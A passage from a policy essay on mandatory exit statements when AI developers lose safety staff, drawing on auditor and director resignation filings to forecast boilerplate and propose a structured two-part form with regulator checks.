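Investors seem to have learned little from the extra detail. An earlier study had found no significant market reaction to the new disclosures. Lennox, Schmidt and Thompson (2022), in *Why are expanded audit reports not informative to investors?*, tested three possible reasons. They found no sign that investors were reacting late, and they found that the risks were relevant to how investors valued the companies. The explanation that fitted best was that investors already knew about the risks, mostly from the companies' earlier annual reports and results announcements.

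The sample might have been too small to show a share price reaction, so Lennox and colleagues calculated the smallest reaction they could reliably detect. It was about 0.19 percent of the share price for each additional risk in a report, or less than £2 million for a company worth £1 billion. They concluded that they would have found any effect large enough to matter.

The reports may also have led managers to take more care over estimates that they knew the auditor would write about. Reid, Carcello and colleagues (2019) found that the quality of companies' accounts improved after the change, without a significant rise in audit fees.

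The *Brydon Review Final Report* (2019), from an official inquiry into British auditing, said that many auditors had "failed to grasp the opportunity" to make their reports more informative, though it acknowledged that many others had taken it.

The US introduced a similar duty for its largest companies in 2019 and extended it to most others the next year. Auditors must describe critical audit matters, the parts of the audit that required especially challenging, subjective or complex judgement, and say how they dealt with them. Burke, Hoitash and colleagues (2023) found little sign that investors reacted to these descriptions, but companies did change the financial statement notes that the auditors had mentioned.

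It is uncertain how far the American wording has converged, but there are good reasons to expect convergence. Four firms audit most large companies, and the same items, such as revenue and goodwill, tend to be difficult to audit every year. A fair test would compare how the same audit firm describes the same item for different clients. If a firm used one text on goodwill for 50 clients with different acquisitions, that text would be boilerplate.

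Exit filings could tell readers more than the British audit-risk disclosures did. Investors had already read about most of the audit risks elsewhere, but the reason for a resignation is often not public, so an expert's account of it could be news. It is hard, though, to find an expert who both knows the reason and will write it down. Few departing British auditors used their resignation letters to report problems. An outside investigator would risk less than a departing researcher, but would have to rely on interviews and records that the developer controls.

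### When disclosure rules last

A well-designed disclosure rule can still weaken after its supporters lose interest. In *Full Disclosure* (2007), Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil explain this partly through politics. Legislatures often require disclosure after a scandal or disaster, while public attention is high. That attention fades because each person gains only a little from the rule, but the companies that bear its costs keep pressing to narrow it.

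Fung, Graham and Weil argue that a disclosure rule is more likely to survive and improve if people can use the information in decisions they already make. It also helps if organised groups defend users' interests and if some of the disclosing companies benefit from better disclosure. Restaurant grades were one of their main examples, which Ho and colleagues point out relied on the Los Angeles evidence. The doubts about illness weaken that example, and by 2015 the Transparency Policy Project, which publishes case studies from the book, had added Ho's earlier criticisms. Their political argument doesn't depend on whether the kitchens became cleaner.

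The mining rule meets the first condition, because fund managers already read SEC filings. An exit rule would be more fragile. Public alarm like that after Jacob Coxon's resignation might help pass one, but the people who benefit would be scattered, while the developers paying for it would be few and rich. Putting the statements on Form 8-K would give investors a reason to keep using them, at least for public companies. A developer whose staff rarely leave over safety disputes might also defend the rule, if readers believed its filings.

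The table compares these features for a rare and disputed event. It also includes dates and letters from the person leaving, which were among the more useful parts of the auditor and director filings. The count is the best-measured feature but gives the least information about any single resignation. A tested answer to a factual question, followed by questions from a regulator, would suit a single resignation better.

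| Feature | What it demands | Strength of the evidence | Does it suit a resignation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts | Clear definitions and events that an outsider records | Fairly strong for mines, despite the disaster that preceded the law | Partly; yearly totals help, but the numbers are small |
| Simple grades | Repeated inspections by one standard | Moderate for customers' choices, weak for health | Poorly |
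| Yes-or-no finding with an outside test | A factual question and records to check | Moderate; a "yes" is much more reliable than a "no" | Well for whether someone objected, poorly for why they left |
| Regulator's questions | Skilled staff, published letters and a second source | Moderate for changes in wording, untested for readers' decisions | Well, if the regulator can also ask the person who left |
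| Independent expert's text | An expert who knows the facts and will write them down | Good for detail, weak for telling investors anything new | Uncertain, because the expert may lack access or stay quiet |
| Dates | Prompt filing after every exit | Modest, from auditor dismissals | Partly; an odd date can prompt a question but not answer it |
| Letter from the person leaving | Time, access to documents and protection from retaliation | Several striking letters, but no reliable rate | Well when someone is willing to write, which many won't be |

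## How a required AI exit statement would degrade

Suppose a legislature adopts none of these design features and only requires that, within 30 days of losing a member of its safety staff, an AI developer publish a statement of why that person left. The law prescribes no form, gives the departing employee no right of reply and assigns nobody to question the statements. Suppose also that the developers it covers lose about 100 safety staff a year in total.

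The table gives a checkable forecast for such a rule, based on the record of auditor and director filings. The probabilities are judgements about how well those precedents fit, not calculated results. For the boilerplate shares, a four-word phrase counts if it appears in at least 60 percent of a year's filings, with no upper limit, and all pronouns are treated as the same word.

| Expected change | Testable version | Deadline | Probability |
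|---|---|---|---|
| Varied first filings | The median filing is less than 30% boilerplate | First year | 45% |
| A shared template | The median filing is more than 50% boilerplate | Third year | 85% |
| A stock denial | At least 70% of filings deny any disagreement about safety | Third year | 75% |
| Relabelled departures | Of leavers who later say they left over safety, at least half have a filing that gives only a reorganisation or a new opportunity as the reason | Fifth year | 65% |
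| Candour after publicity | At least three-quarters of filings that admit a dispute concern one already in the press or on social media | Fifth year | 70% |

### Varied first filings

In the first months, no tested wording would exist and no plaintiff would yet have quoted a filing in court. Someone in Mara Lind's own department might draft the statement about her:

> Mara Lind left on 3 March after four years on our evaluations team. She plans to return to university research. She also told us that this winter's testing schedule was too short, and we are reviewing it.

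The evidence on whether new duties start this way is mixed. In 2020 the SEC began requiring public companies to describe their workforces, with little guidance on what to include. The first year's texts differed widely in length, tone and use of figures, but this variety evidently did not make most of them informative. Larcker, Tayan and Yu (2021), in *Human Capital Disclosure*, judged most to be boilerplate without useful numbers, although some companies were open about how they managed staff.

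Those disclosures also improved in some ways. In *Key Themes Emerge in the Second Year of Human Capital Management Disclosure*, the consultancy Aon compared 496 filings by S&P 500 companies with the previous year's and found that companies were giving more detail on the most common topics, especially diversity. Many companies probably had good news to report on diversity at the time. A developer has less reason to add detail about why its researchers resign.

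American auditors had almost no period of experiment. Griffith, Rousseau and Zehms (2023) interviewed 30 senior auditors at seven firms for *Old Institutions, New Report* and found that the large firms had held trial runs in 2017 and 2018, before they had to start describing critical audit matters in 2019. AI developers have less practice at this than auditors, but their lawyers have at least as much, and legislatures usually give notice before a duty begins. The table therefore gives slightly less than even odds that the first filings will vary.

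### A shared template

By the third year, Lind's statement would more likely read:

> Mara Lind has notified the company of her decision to resign, effective 3 March 2027, to pursue other professional opportunities. The company thanks Ms Lind for her service and wishes her continued success.

The auditors' experience is the best guide to how this happens, because the new duty was meant to replace standard text with details of each audit. Griffith and colleagues found that the auditors followed several informal rules. The most important was "don't be an outlier". They matched other auditors in how many matters they reported, which topics they chose and how they worded them, since an unusual report might draw an inspector's attention or upset a client. Reporting no matters was taboo, so they made sure to include at least one that would recur every year. They drafted from their firm's templates,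 and its national office reviewed the text several times. Many of those involved doubted that the work would help investors.

British audit reports, which have a longer history, moved in the same direction. *Back to where it started?* (2024) finds that, over time, expanded reports became more similar to the previous year's and to those of similar companies, and contained more boilerplate. It concludes that audit firms had developed "standard text modules" for describing risks.

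The decline can start quickly. CFO Dive describes a study of 5,391 annual reports filed between June 2019 and May 2021, which found that American auditors disclosed fewer critical matters in their second year than in their first. Mentions of tax positions fell by 6 percent, and descriptions of one kind of audit test fell by 12 percent. The changes were modest, and the pandemic fell in the middle of the period. The researchers suspected auditors and managers had noticed that companies with more of these disclosures had more volatile share prices.

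Disclosures can get shorter without becoming less informative. Calabrese and colleagues found that the number and length of these disclosures fell significantly over the first four years but still varied with the client's size, complexity, liquidity and uncertainty. An auditor using a template must still choose which parts of the accounts to mention, and that choice can be informative, whereas a template that gives every leaver's reason as "other professional opportunities" leaves nothing to choose.

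The shared template is the part of the forecast most likely to prove right. Few developers would file, and they would probably hire from a small group of law firms that could read every earlier statement in an afternoon. Pressure from a regulator could keep the statements from becoming alike, but the plain rule doesn't provide for any.

### A stock denial of disagreement

The next addition would probably be a sentence that lawyers adapted from the rule on directors:

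> Ms Lind's decision was not the result of any disagreement with the company on any matter relating to the safety of its models, policies or practices.

Developers would add this sentence even though the plain rule would not require it, because reporters would ask about a dispute anyway. Once most filings contained the denial, omitting it would look like admitting a dispute. Lawyers were already recommending such denials in 2005, the year after the SEC strengthened its disclosure rule for departing directors. Eckstein and Granov want the SEC to make companies state whether a director's resignation stemmed from disagreement. That would give regulators a definite statement to disprove, but it would also put the sentence in every filing.

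A company can omit or deny a dispute without anyone there believing they are lying, as Hewlett-Packard did when Thomas Perkins resigned from its board. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Hewlett-Packard Company* (2007), the minutes of the board meeting about leaks record that Perkins "restated his strong objections to the process" before he quit and walked out. The company's general counsel and outside lawyers advised that he had disagreed only with the chairman, not with the company about its operations, policies or practices. On that reading, Hewlett-Packard did not have to give his reasons.

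The SEC rejected this argument, but the company had filed its report on 22 May 2006 and disclosed nothing more until 6 September, after Perkins and SEC staff began asking questions. It then settled without admitting wrongdoing and paid no fine (Parloff, 2007, *HP settles with SEC in dispute arising from leak probe*). Lawyers for Lind's employer could reason the same way, describing her objection as a disagreement with Paul Reyes about a release date and concluding that she had no disagreement with the company about safety.

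It is less certain that companies would include the denial than that they would use the template, because some lawyers would rather leave out a sentence that a former employee might disprove. A bland statement that the employee left to pursue other opportunities is harder to disprove.

### Reorganisations and new opportunities

A developer that knows about a dispute can also choose a different event to report:

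> As part of the integration of safety evaluation into its product teams, the company has eliminated the role of head of biosecurity testing. Ms Lind has decided to explore new opportunities.

Every word of this could be true even if Lind's objection to the release of Model K was one reason for abolishing her post, or if she objected to the reorganisation itself. AI developers reorganise often enough to make the explanation plausible. OpenAI, for example, has dissolved both its Superalignment and Mission Alignment teams since 2024.

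Companies have long preferred neutral labels for awkward exits. Eckstein and Granov describe how Walmart called chief executive Michael Duke's 2013 departure a retirement, although press reports had described shareholder pressure over a bribery scandal in Mexico. Citigroup reported in 2007 that Charles Prince had resigned as chief executive, without mentioning the bank's heavy losses or investors' criticism of him. Neither company had to explain an executive's exit, so these cases show only which words companies use when they are free to choose.

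Open-ended disclosure rules also seem to encourage positive answers. *Human Capital Disclosure and Workforce Turnover* compares what companies wrote about staff turnover after two SEC rules. Both rules led companies to write more, but the tone became more cautionary after the 2005 risk factor rule, which told companies to discuss risks, and more positive after the looser 2020 rule on workforces. The plain exit rule is loose in the same way as the 2020 rule.

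Relabelling can start before anyone leaves. If Lind's title had been "member of technical staff" and her team had belonged to the product division, her employer might have decided that she was not safety staff and filed nothing. Filings would then fall, and the developer would seem to be keeping its safety researchers. The relabelling forecast is given only 65 percent partly because outsiders would struggle to detect this, and partly because many reorganisations really do cause people to leave.

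### Candour about disputes that are already public

Some filings would still admit a dispute, most often after the leaver had described it to the world:

> As previously reported, Ms Lind has expressed concerns about the timing of the Model K release. The company respects her views but does not agree with her account of the testing process.

Of the four S&P 500 companies in Eckstein and Granov's sample that disclosed a dispute, two did so after earlier publicity. This precedent is suggestive, but four companies are too few to show that candour comes only after publicity, so the forecast is that it will usually come then.

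Timing makes this more likely for AI developers. Jacob Coxon and Mrinank Sharma announced their exits on social media immediately, but a developer with 30 days to file could wait to see whether the departing employee spoke publicly. Companies have delayed bad news before. Eckstein and Granov cite Carter and Soo's study of 5,736 Form 8-Ks from 1993, more than 26 percent of which were late. The reports that companies postponed included negative ones, such as director resignations.

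A regulator might respond to years of empty filings by narrowing the duty instead of improving it. British auditors had to explain how far each audit could have detected fraud and other irregularities, and critics complained that the explanations were boilerplate. The Financial Reporting Council proposed limiting the requirement to a smaller group of audits, and most respondents supported the proposal. AI developers could likewise cite their own boilerplate as evidence that exit filings are a waste of time.

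### What 100 exits would tell a reader

The wording matters less than what a reader can infer from it. In an example with assumed figures, 20 of 100 departing employees have a safety dispute with their employers. The employers disclose two of those disputes and report none that did not happen. The other 98 filings all contain "no disagreement".

Before reading Lind's filing, someone who knew only these totals would put the chance that she had a dispute at 20 percent. If the filing contains the denial, she is one of 98 people, 18 of whom had a dispute, so the chance is about 18 percent.

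Chance of a dispute after a denial = 18 ÷ 98 = 18.4 percent

The denial appears in 18 of the 20 disputed cases and in all 80 of the others, which gives it a likelihood ratio of 0.9. Reading it lowers the reader's estimate of the chance of a dispute by less than two percentage points.

| Disputes disclosed, out of 20 | Filings with a denial | Denials that hide a dispute | Chance of a dispute after a denial |
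|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20 | 20.0% |
| 2 | 98 | 18 | 18.4% |
| 10 | 90 | 10 | 11.1% |
| 16 | 84 | 4 | 4.8% |
| 19 | 81 | 1 | 1.2% |

If employers disclosed half of the disputes, a denial would reduce the chance that a dispute had occurred from 20 percent to about 11 percent. That is a real improvement, but one denial in nine would still hide a dispute. To bring the chance below 5 percent, employers would have to disclose 16 of the 20 disputes.

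A denial would only slightly lower the chance that a leaver had a dispute, whether disputes are common or rare. If 40 of the 100 leavers had one and employers disclosed a tenth of those disputes, a denial would lower the chance from 40 to 37.5 percent. If only five had one, the chance would fall from 5 to about 4.5 percent.

A reader who follows the news may learn nothing from the denial. Suppose the press had already reported the two disclosed disputes. Before opening any filings, this reader would set those two people aside, leaving 98 leavers and 18 disputes, or an 18.4 percent chance that any given leaver had a dispute. All 98 filings contain the denial, so reading one leaves that chance unchanged.

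Two disclosures in 100 exits may also be optimistic. At the rate of about 0.1 percent for directors and executives of S&P 500 companies, 100 exits a year would produce one disclosed dispute about every ten years. If 20 of the people leaving each year had disputes, readers would learn of about one in every 200 disputes from the filings. The earlier figure of 1.6 percent for independent directors would produce one or two disclosures a year, close to the number in the example. Although the higher rate would bring many more disputes to light, a denial should be about equally reassuring at either rate.

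Degraded filings would still record who left and when. The surprise departures that Fahlenbrach and colleagues studied were a warning sign regardless of the reasons given. A complete public list of safety exits could be similarly useful if readers also knew each team's size, but a legislature could require that list without requiring explanations.

### Why AI staff might be more candid

Safety researchers, unlike directors and auditors, can reach a large audience without a newspaper or a company filing, as Coxon did on X. A developer that denied a dispute in the same week as such a post would look foolish, so publicity should push some employers to file honestly.

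This audience helps only when the person leaving wants it. In *Why I Left Anthropic*, Mrinank Sharma wrote that he had not expected his letter to spread so widely and had wanted to say goodbye before "a period of quiet". Others who saw how widely it spread may prefer to say nothing in public.

Many AI staff also have unusually strong convictions about their work. Some have given up or risked large sums to speak. Nolan reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI developers, including senior researchers, signed a letter calling for tools to slow down automated AI development. Signing with 1,300 others is much safer than criticising an employer alone, so the letter is better evidence of how common the concern is than of how many people would describe a particular dispute.

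People who leave may also get support from people who stay. Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks publicly backed parts of Coxon's warning while still working at Anthropic. It is hard to imagine a serving director, or a partner in the departing audit firm, doing the same. But the warning they backed was general, and a reader checking a filing about Lind would need colleagues to confirm an account of a particular meeting or decision.

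The most important difference may be the employers themselves. A bank that admitted its finance chief had left over false accounts could collapse, but Anthropic has already told investors that AI might cause human extinction, and Dario Amodei said he mostly agreed with Coxon. Such a company should suffer little harm from admitting that a researcher left because of worries about AI in general. It would suffer much more if it admitted that she left because Reyes released Model K with 60 percent of its tests complete, and that admission might give a plaintiff a case.

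If these differences doubled the number of disclosed disputes in the example from two to four, the chance of a dispute despite a denial would fall from 18.4 percent to 16.7 percent (16 in 96).

### Why they might be less candid

Equity gives departing employees a reason to stay silent, as it does directors, and shares make up much more of many AI employees' wealth than of a typical director's. Anthropic's listing gives its shares a daily price, so a former employee can now see what a damaging letter might cost them. Some people may eventually speak more freely because they can sell their shares, but others with unvested shares still depend on the company's goodwill.

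The employee may plan to give the money away. A commenter under the essay *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* had made a binding pledge to give half of their equity to charity and expected to donate most of the rest, but had not yet been able to sell any. Someone in that position might stay quiet for the sake of the causes the shares would support.

Trade secrets are a bigger obstacle in AI than in accounting. If a company and its auditor argue about revenue, the number usually appears in the published accounts. The evidence in a safety dispute may be a test result for an unreleased model, and publishing it could help a competitor or someone planning an attack. In a June 2024 letter, current and former staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind complained that "broad confidentiality agreements" stopped them from raising concerns with anyone but the companies themselves, according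 to Computer Weekly's *AI firms can't be trusted to voluntarily share risk information*. Some signed anonymously. OpenAI replied that it had internal channels for concerns and needed to keep its technology from malicious actors. Both sides had a point, but a developer could use OpenAI's argument about malicious actors to justify a filing that mentioned only "confidential technical matters".

The job market is also small. A director can look for a seat at thousands of companies, but only a handful of developers train the most capable models. A researcher who has publicly accused one developer may worry about getting hired at the others, especially if the accused company's former managers now work there. This pressure is weaker for well-known researchers, whom rivals may want to hire anyway, and for those who plan to move to a university, a charity or a government institute.

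Finally, nobody has settled what counts as safety. Accountants argue about how to apply their standards, but they share a set of standards, and the auditor rule defines a disagreement partly by what the auditor would have put in its report. AI safety has no equivalent test. Zoë Hitzig's objection to advertising could be a safety dispute because it concerned users' vulnerability, or a business dispute because it concerned revenue. Hewlett-Packard's lawyers found a way around a definition as broad as "operations, policies or practices", so lawyers should find "safety matters" easier to get around.

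On balance, these differences suggest that people who leave AI companies will speak publicly more often than departing directors do, but that their employers' filings will be no more informative than those about directors. Audience, conviction and supportive colleagues mostly affect what leavers publish themselves. Under the plain rule only the company files, and confidentiality and vague definitions affect what it files.

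### When the leaver contradicts the filing

A false denial might do more harm than an uninformative one if it made people doubt a former employee who later told the truth. Suppose Lind gives an interview a year after leaving and describes the dispute over Model K. Before learning about her employer's filing, a reader thinks her account is 80 percent likely to be accurate, or odds of 4 to 1.

A reader who knew that developers deny nine disputes in ten would use the likelihood ratio of 0.9 from the example. The odds that Lind was telling the truth would fall to 3.6 to 1, or 78 percent, so the denial would hardly damage her credibility. A reader who trusted the filings and believed that developers disclose nine disputes in ten would use a ratio of 0.1, and the odds would fall to 0.4 to 1, or 29 percent.

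How much she suffers therefore depends on how much readers overrate the filings. Investors seem to overrate them somewhat, judging by their muted reaction to the harmless reasons for leaving that Bar-Hava and colleagues studied. That evidence is indirect because it concerns how investors priced a company, not whom they believed when two accounts conflicted. Professional investors also have more experience with company filings than most people who would hear Lind's interview.

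A denial could also discourage her from giving the interview, because describing the dispute would mean accusing her former employer of publishing a false statement. Eckstein and Granov suggest that companies could sue directors for defamation if they resign in protest in bad faith, and a researcher acting in good faith might still fear the legal bill.

Sometimes the denial would help the departing employee instead, because it commits the company to a position on a known date, which she could contradict with an email. Perkins got Hewlett-Packard's account corrected, but he was a wealthy investor and the board's minutes recorded his objections. A researcher who raised her concerns in conversation, or whose messages stayed on a company laptop, would have much less evidence. She would be in the worst position if she had approved the bland wording when she left, perhaps as part of a severance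 agreement, because her employer could then quote it against her.

### Findings that would prove the forecast wrong

The simplest evidence against the forecast would be a large number of disclosed disputes. With 100 exits a year, if employers disclose a dispute in 2 percent of exits, six or more disclosures would occur in only about one year in 65. If they disclose a dispute in 10 percent of exits, which is half of all disputes in the example, six or more would occur in about 94 percent of years. A single year with six or more would therefore be strong evidence that employers were more candid than expected.

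The number of disclosures would not be conclusive, because nobody would know how many disputes occurred. Six disclosures out of 20 disputes would be much better than the forecast, but six out of 60 would match its assumption that employers disclose one in ten. Researchers could estimate the total by confidentially asking everyone who left, a year or two later, whether a safety disagreement had contributed to their decision. They would need a high response rate, since people with a grievance might be more eager or more afraid to answer.

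Such a survey could refute the forecast in two ways. It might find 20 disputes, of which the filings had disclosed ten or more, or it might find only three, of which the filings had disclosed two. In the second case the denials would be repetitive but almost always true, and a reader could put the chance that a given denial hid a dispute at about 1 percent. Disclosures would then be rare because disputes were rare, and the suspicion found throughout the research on directors would not apply to AI developers.

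Checking whether each dispute was public before the employer admitted it would test the claim about publicity. If employers admitted ten disputes in five years and the public hadn't already known about three or more of them, that part of the forecast would have failed. Leavers' later accounts could test the claim about relabelling, but a survey would be better there too, because people who speak publicly are probably the ones whose employers were least likely to hide the dispute.

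More specific wording would be evidence against the forecast that filings will turn into templates. It would not by itself show that the filings worked, because a detailed statement can still leave out the dispute.

The most likely way for the forecast to fail is that one large developer is frank from the start. If its early filings described real disputes and it suffered little for them, researchers might prefer to work there and rivals might find their own denials embarrassing. The auditors' fear of standing out would then encourage candour, because an empty filing would be unusual. Better filings would not refute the forecast if a regulator had begun questioning developers or collecting letters from people who leave, because the forecast covers only a rule without those checks.

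## Drafting an exit form and checking it each year

The plain rule fails mainly because the developer chooses which question to answer and nobody checks the answer, and a drafter can change both. The model form below assumes about 60 safety exits a year, a regulator with one or two examiners, and a law that lets people who leave answer even if their contracts forbid it. Nobody has tried such a form on AI developers, so its design rests on judgement as well as the record of other filings.

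### Who writes the statement

The developer has the records, but also the strongest reason to leave things out. The person leaving knows why she left, but may have no copies of her messages. She may also choose not to write anything, since departing British auditors rarely used their right to make a written statement. A joint statement is probably the worst choice, though it seems fair, because both sides may prefer bland wording.

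The model form has two parts, which the developer and the leaver complete separately. The developer must complete Part A. Part B is optional and includes a box for "I prefer not to say". The regulator sends Part B to everyone who leaves, so that receiving it does not mark a person as a complainer.

The main objection to Part B is that an angry employee could use it to settle a score, and some will. But readers can discount an angry statement and the developer can reply to it, which they can do only if the employee has written one.

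### Narrative or closed questions

An open question lets a developer report something the drafter did not foresee, but it also lets the developer answer with a template. A closed question produces a "yes" or "no" that an examiner can disprove, although lawyers will look for gaps in its definitions. Most developers will give the same answer, "no", which does little harm if readers treat it as weak evidence and somebody checks a sample.

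The wording of the closed question matters a great deal. If the form asks "Did she disagree with the company about safety?", a company could make the argument that Hewlett-Packard's lawyers made about Thomas Perkins. "Did she object in writing?" is easier to check, but objecting is part of a safety researcher's job. Suppose that 20 of 60 leavers left at least partly over safety. If 18 of those 20 (90 percent) had objected to something in writing in the past year, and so had 24 of the other 40 (60 percent), a "yes" has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5.

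A narrower question works better. The model form covers only objections that were raised in the 90 days before the person gave notice and that the developer rejected or left open. If 12 of the 20 people with a dispute and 4 of the 40 without one had such an objection, the ratio is 60 ÷ 10, or 6, and an honest "yes" raises the chance of a dispute from one in three to three in four. The question still misses eight of the 20 disputes, so the form also needs space for the leaver's own words. Part B therefore has two closed questions, on whether Part A is accurate and whether a safety disagreement contributed to the departure, followed by 300 words of free text.

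### Facts that someone can check

Part A has no question about motive. The table lists what the developer must state, how an examiner could check it and how a developer might evade it.

| Part A: the developer states | Check | Likely evasion |
|---|---|---|
| Job title, team, date of notice and last day | Payroll records | Changing titles so that fewer people count as safety staff |
| Who ended the job: the employee, the developer, both by agreement, or a contract that ran out | Resignation or dismissal letter | Pressing someone to resign |
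| Whether it will refill the role, and the team's size a year ago and now | Job advertisements and later filings | Advertising a post it does not mean to fill |
| Any written objection about a model's risks from the last 90 days that it rejected or left open, with the date, the model and who decided | Emails and Part B | Encouraging staff to object in person |
| Any confidentiality, non-disparagement or severance terms that the leaver signed or declined | The contracts | Making the offer orally |
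| Which officer searched the records, and which records | An interview with the officer | Searching too little |

Readers need to know what type of clause someone signed to interpret a blank Part B. A person who signed a non-disparagement clause may stay quiet to be safe, even when the clause does not legally apply, so readers can infer less from her silence than from that of someone who refused to sign. Developers will object that contract terms are private, but the regulator needs only the type of clause, not the sum of money.

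A developer's plans to refill a role can change, and open objections eventually get a response, so the model form requires the developer to update its answers on both after six months. Cooley notes a similar case, in which a company whose auditor leaves in the middle of an audit may have to amend its filing once the audit ends.

To discourage developers from leaving safety objections unrecorded, the rule could entitle staff to a dated, numbered receipt for any objection they raise, including one made in a meeting. A departing employee could then cite the receipt number in Part B without taking any documents.

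### Whether the leaver sees the text first

A leaver who sees the developer's statement before publication can correct its mistakes, but she may also soften her own account to match it or end up negotiating with the developer. She needs more time to reply than Zivo gave Andrew Dahl.

The model form handles this with a sealed exchange. Both sides send their parts to the regulator within ten days of the departure. The regulator then swaps them, gives each side ten more days to reply, and publishes everything by day 30. Neither side can fit its first account to the other's, so any agreement or contradiction between the first accounts is better evidence. The disadvantage is delay, since a Form 8-K would appear weeks earlier and a leaver who wants attention will have posted on X before the regulator publishes.

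### Follow-up questions and false denials

Under the model form, only the regulator may demand answers. Journalists and investors might ask sharper questions, but a duty to answer all of them would be open-ended. If the regulator sends each side one letter about each of 60 exits a year, it sends 120 letters, or two to three a week, which one examiner could manage. An examiner who hopes to work for a developer one day may ask gentle questions. The regulator should therefore publish its letters, with secrets removed, so that outsiders can see what it failed to ask.

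The penalty could be modeled on SB 53's fines of up to $1 million or on Illinois's daily fine. According to METR, Illinois can fine a developer $1,000 a day for false information in the disclosure statement it must file to operate a frontier model, so a false denial that stood for a year would cost $365,000. The advantage of a daily fine is that the developer can stop it by correcting the filing.

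Very heavy penalties could backfire. If one missed email could ruin a developer, the developer would report every minor complaint as an open objection, and readers would soon learn little from a "yes". The model form therefore penalises a denial only if the officer who signed it knew it was false, or would have known after a proper search. It does not penalise statements about why someone left, because an outsider can seldom prove them wrong.

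### Mara Lind's exit on two forms

Mara Lind's dispute over Model K shows how much the form matters. Suppose first that it has a single open question, "Why did this employee leave?" Her employer answers:

> Mara Lind left in March to pursue new opportunities. We are grateful for her contribution to our safety work, which continues.

On the structured form, Part A would look like this:

| Question | The developer's answer |
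|---|---|
| Job and dates | Biosecurity evaluator; gave notice and left on 3 March 2027 |
| Who ended the job | The employee |
| Refilling the role | No; the team had 14 people a year ago and has 11 now |
| Rejected or open objections | One, dated 12 February, to releasing Model K before outside tests finished; the chief executive rejected it on 20 February |
| Contract terms | Confidentiality agreement signed on joining; non-disparagement clause offered with severance pay and declined |

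Lind writes in Part B:

> Part A is accurate but leaves out how far the tests had got. The Dunmore Institute had finished 60 percent of the tests when Paul Reyes approved the release. I had asked for three more weeks. His decision to approve the release was the main reason I left.

After the exchange, her employer replies that the remaining tests repeated earlier ones and that their results have not changed its view of the model.

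The answer to the open question contains only a month and a stock phrase. If a third of leavers have a safety dispute, readers should still put the chance that Lind had one at about a third. Part A alone raises that chance to three in four, using the figures above. Part B adds that the dispute was her main reason for leaving, and the reply adds a claim that the Dunmore Institute could confirm or deny. The form can't establish whether releasing Model K was dangerous, but a regulator can use it to decide which tests to ask about.

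The structured form is also more useful when people don't cooperate. If Lind leaves Part B blank, readers can still see that she resigned 11 days after the chief executive overruled her. If her employer falsely reports no objections but she describes one, readers have two conflicting accounts and an email that can settle the matter. The worst case is when the employer falsely reports no objections and the person leaving says nothing. Readers then see only a shrinking team, an unfilled post and a declined clause, which are reasons to ask questions but don't establish a dispute, so catching these cases takes a separate check.

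### A yearly check of 60 filings

Suppose developers file 60 exit statements in the form's first year. They report a rejected or open objection in five and deny any dispute in the other 55. The regulator picks 15 of the people covered by those 55 statements at random. An examiner asks each, in confidence, whether a disagreement about safety contributed to their leaving, and four say it did.

Hidden share = 4 ÷ 15 = 27 percent

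At that rate, the 55 denials would include about 15 hidden disputes. Developers reported five others, about a quarter of the roughly 20 total.

The sample is small, so the estimate has a wide margin of error. The usual formula for a 95 percent margin, adjusted for sampling from a small group, is:

Margin of error = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n) × √((N − n) ÷ (N − 1))

Here p is the hidden share, n is the 15 people interviewed and N is the 55 who could have been. The two square roots come to 0.114 and 0.86, so the margin is 0.19. The hidden share is therefore 27 percent, give or take 19 points. The formula is only approximate for such small numbers, but an exact calculation, which counts the possible samples, gives a range of 6 to 28 hidden disputes, or 11 to 51 percent of the denials. The range is wide, but even its low end is higher than the number of disputes reported in the filings.

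The regulator should decide before the interviews how many hidden disputes will trigger a rewrite of the questions. Suppose it can tolerate five among 55 denials. If there were exactly five, a random sample of 15 denials would include four or more of them in only about one year in 60, so finding four or more should trigger a rewrite. The sample would include three or more in about one year in eight, so finding three is a reason to interview another 15 people before deciding.

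A sample of 15 is still too small to rely on because it will often miss a serious problem. The table assumes that everyone the examiner approaches answers honestly.

| Leavers interviewed | Margin of error | Disputes that trigger a rewrite | Chance of a needless rewrite (5 hidden) | Chance of catching a bad form (15 hidden) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | ±19 points | 4 | 2% | 65% |
| 30 | ±11 points | 5 | 4% | 99% |
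| All 55 | none | 6 | 0% | 100% |

Thirty interviews would take an examiner a few weeks, and they greatly reduce the risk of keeping a bad form for another year.

Refusals could distort the result more than chance does. If the examiner had to approach 20 people to get the 15 interviews, the hidden share among those 20 could range from 20 percent, if none of the five who refused had a dispute, to 45 percent, if all five did. The regulator should publish both figures.

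The regulator should also find out why the form missed each dispute. Suppose two of the four leavers had objected only in meetings, one had objected four months before giving notice, and one had emailed the chief executive the week before she resigned. Better questions could have caught the first three. The regulator could ask about objections that a manager heard in person and lengthen the window from 90 days to 180, though a longer window will also pick up more routine objections. The existing question did cover the email, and the developer answered falsely, so that case calls for an investigation.

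But leavers may not speak freely if they think an interview will lead to an investigation of their former employer. The examiner should promise to pass on nothing without permission, although this makes the check less of a deterrent, even if it remains a good way to measure false denials. Suppose 40 percent of leavers with a hidden dispute would give permission. If the examiner interviews 15 of the 55 leavers, a false denial has an 11 percent chance of leading to a case. A developer that would lose $500,000 by being candid is then better off lying unless the fine exceeds about $4.6 million. If the examiner interviews all 55, that threshold falls to $1.25 million, which is still above SB 53's maximum fine.

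Frequent rewrites make it hard to compare filings from one year to the next. The regulator should keep the questions on dates, team size and contract terms the same, and change the wording on objections only when the yearly check shows a need to.

### What American courts allow a state to ask

The First Amendment protects companies as well as people from having to say what the government wants. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes three tests that courts apply to disclosure laws, and whether an exit rule survives could depend on which one a judge chooses. Strict scrutiny, the usual test when a law dictates content, requires a compelling reason and a narrowly tailored rule, and the state rarely wins under it. Intermediate scrutiny applies to commercial speech, which is roughly speech connected to a sale. It requires a substantial state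 interest and a rule that directly serves that interest without going further than necessary. The most lenient test, named after the 1985 *Zauderer* case, covers commercial disclosures that are "purely factual and uncontroversial".

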